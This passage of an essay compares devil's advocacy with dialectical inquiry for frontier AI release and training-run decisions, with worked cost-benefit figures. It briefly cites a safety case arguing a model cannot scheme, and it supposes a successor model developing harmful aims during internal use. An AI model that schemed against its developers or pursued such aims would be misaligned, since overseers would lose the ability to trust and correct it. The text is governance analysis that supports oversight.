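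A later paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommends that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. For the flaw-finding model, the invalidating behaviour could be one confirmed instance of a customer obtaining working attack code. The paper also suggests that counter-cases could help a developer and its reviewers argue through several rounds, although its own project had time for only one round.

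*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a well-written safety case no longer proves that anyone understands it, because companies are in a hurry and increasingly use AI to write documents. It proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them. A simple version would still be useful here. Before voting, each executive could say what should happen to the plan if the rival launched next week. An executive who cannot answer has probably missed the main point of the debate.

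### When delay adds risk

In this case the counterplan was the more cautious plan, but it need not be. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written when Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for four months, argues that holding a model back can be dangerous. The developer's staff meanwhile keep using the model, and it may help build a more capable successor. If that successor has harmful aims, they probably came from the work inside the company, so the time to intervene was before that work began. Delay also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Outside researchers have less chance to study the model, governments have less time to react, and a few people have more power.

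A team that took this argument seriously would write a very different counterplan for the flaw-finding model. The team might propose launching in three days and forbidding staff to use the model to build its successor until customers have had it for a month. The essay similarly recommends that if a model can automate most or all AI research, developers should release it to the public before using it for that research.

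The essay also gives the main objections to early release. Early release probably increases misuse in the short term. It also lets other companies use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the essay describes as perhaps the biggest drawback. The essay therefore recommends that a company not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use.

For the flaw-finding model, the main danger is what hackers could do in the next few weeks, which is where delay is most likely to help, according to the essay itself. Its argument is fairly weak against four weeks of vetted access, but would be much stronger against an open-ended restriction while staff used the model to build the next one. The executives can answer most of the objection by restricting internal use for the same four weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to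 address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic did both in late 2026. It postponed a model's release, limited employees' use of it, and said it might wait longer if its safeguards were not good enough by January.

Devil's advocacy can also test a plan to delay release, because the critic attacks whatever the company proposes. If the safety team had proposed eight weeks of vetted access, the critics should have asked which defenders would be left without help and what staff would do with the model in the meantime. A company that appoints critics only for plans to launch will tend to overlook the risks of waiting.

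### How much does the review have to achieve?

Suppose each week of delay costs the company $10 million and a wrong release costs $1 billion. Dialectical inquiry led to a four-week delay, so it cost $40 million. Staff time hardly matters by comparison, since 66 days at $3,000 a day comes to about $200,000. The review pays for itself if

reduction in the chance of a wrong release × $1 billion > $40 million

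Dialectical inquiry therefore has to reduce that chance by more than 4 percentage points. Devil's advocacy delayed the launch by one week, so it has to reduce the chance by only 1 point. Dialectical inquiry is worth choosing over devil's advocacy only if its reduction is more than 3 points larger than the one devil's advocacy would have achieved.

Whether a reduction of 4 percentage points is large depends on the starting risk. If 10% of such releases would be wrong without a review, the review must prevent more than 40% of those wrong releases to save more than it costs. If only 3% would be wrong, even a perfect review would save $30 million on average, less than its $40 million cost.

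A review can also stop a good release. Suppose the starting risk is 10%, the review prevents half of the wrong releases, and it blocks one sound release in ten, at a cost of $100 million each time. Its average benefit is

0.10 × 0.50 × $1 billion − 0.90 × 0.10 × $100 million = $41 million

which barely covers the delay. A critic who raises too many false alarms would make the review a bad bargain.

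The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a wrong release would cost people outside the company another $9 billion, the review needs to reduce the risk by only 0.4 points. Delay can also harm outsiders, such as a hospital waiting for help with its software, and a fair calculation would count that harm against the review.

The company needs to know how often organised dissent prevents a wrong release, but no experiment has measured this. Researchers have instead measured judges' ratings, simulated profits and choices with a known right answer. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, AI help raised the share of groups that chose correctly by 24 percentage points, six times the improvement this company needs. But the researchers had designed the task so that most groups would fail without help. That result is weak evidence about launch plans, most of which may be sound.

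A direct experiment is also impractical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 6%, researchers would need more than 700 releases with the review and as many without it. They would also have to know which releases were wrong, which is especially hard for those the review stopped. Researchers could plant flaws to estimate the share a procedure catches, but this wouldn't show how many real plans contain one. Executives will have to guess that figure, but they can use the calculation to see how high it must be to justify the review. On these numbers, someone who thinks 3% of launches are wrong can't consistently support a $40 million review.

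### Deciding whether to start a training run

The same company now wants to start a training run much larger than its last. Its plan assumes that staff can forecast the new model's abilities, that they will notice a dangerous ability in time to stop, that nobody will steal the weights, and that rivals will train a similar model anyway. Staff cannot test the model before training it, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models.

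A devil's advocate would ask which results should stop the run, and who would stop it. The advocate might find that the plan has only one safety test, halfway through. That is risky because testing an early version can give a misleading picture of the model. AISI saw a later version of Mythos Preview complete an exercise that no model had finished before. The proposers could fix the plan by adding tests at regular points and giving a named person the authority to pause the run.

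Under dialectical inquiry, a second team might assume that forecasts will miss an important ability. It could propose training a smaller model first, using what staff learn from it to improve the safeguards, and only then deciding on the larger run. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed slowing AI development by either limiting the computing power available for research or blocking training and release until safeguards catch up. He prefers pauses in training because they reward companies for making the technology safer. A debate between the full run and only one of these options would leave out the other.

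The extra time dialectical inquiry takes is easier to justify here than before a release. A company usually plans a large run months ahead, so two weeks of debate need not delay it. If the run has to wait, the computers can do other work, though the company may still fall behind its rivals. A mistake is also harder to undo once the weights exist. Even the essay against delaying public release favours slowing development, so its main objection does not apply to a cautious counterplan at this stage. The idea of a trial can also apply here, since Clymer and colleagues say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training.

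### When is devil's advocacy enough?

Neither procedure has proved reliably better in experiments, so the choice depends mainly on the decision and on the people available:

| | Devil's advocacy is enough | Dialectical inquiry is worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a mistake | The company can withdraw access within a day | The decision is an open-weight release or a large training run |
| Options | Executives have already compared the realistic plans | Several plans could work, but staff have written up only one |
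| Source of disagreement | A quick test could settle it | People accept the test results but disagree about what they mean |
| Time and staff | There are a few days and one or two qualified critics | There are about two weeks and a second team that knows the model |
| Meeting | Executives will mostly read documents alone | Both teams can argue in front of the executives |

These conditions can conflict. If a company must decide on an open-weight release within three days, the decision calls for a counterplan, but there is no time to write one. It is usually better to postpone the deadline, because the company cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

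When the conditions are mixed, a company can reasonably begin with a critique, which takes little work, and ask for a counterplan if an important objection remains after every repair to the original plan. In the release case, the objection about the unrepaired flaws remained because better filters would not give defenders time to fix them. A week had passed by the time the safety team replied, leaving too little time for a new team to learn about the model, write a counterplan and debate it before the launch date. A company that wants the option of a counterplan should choose the second team at the start and give it the test results as they arrive.
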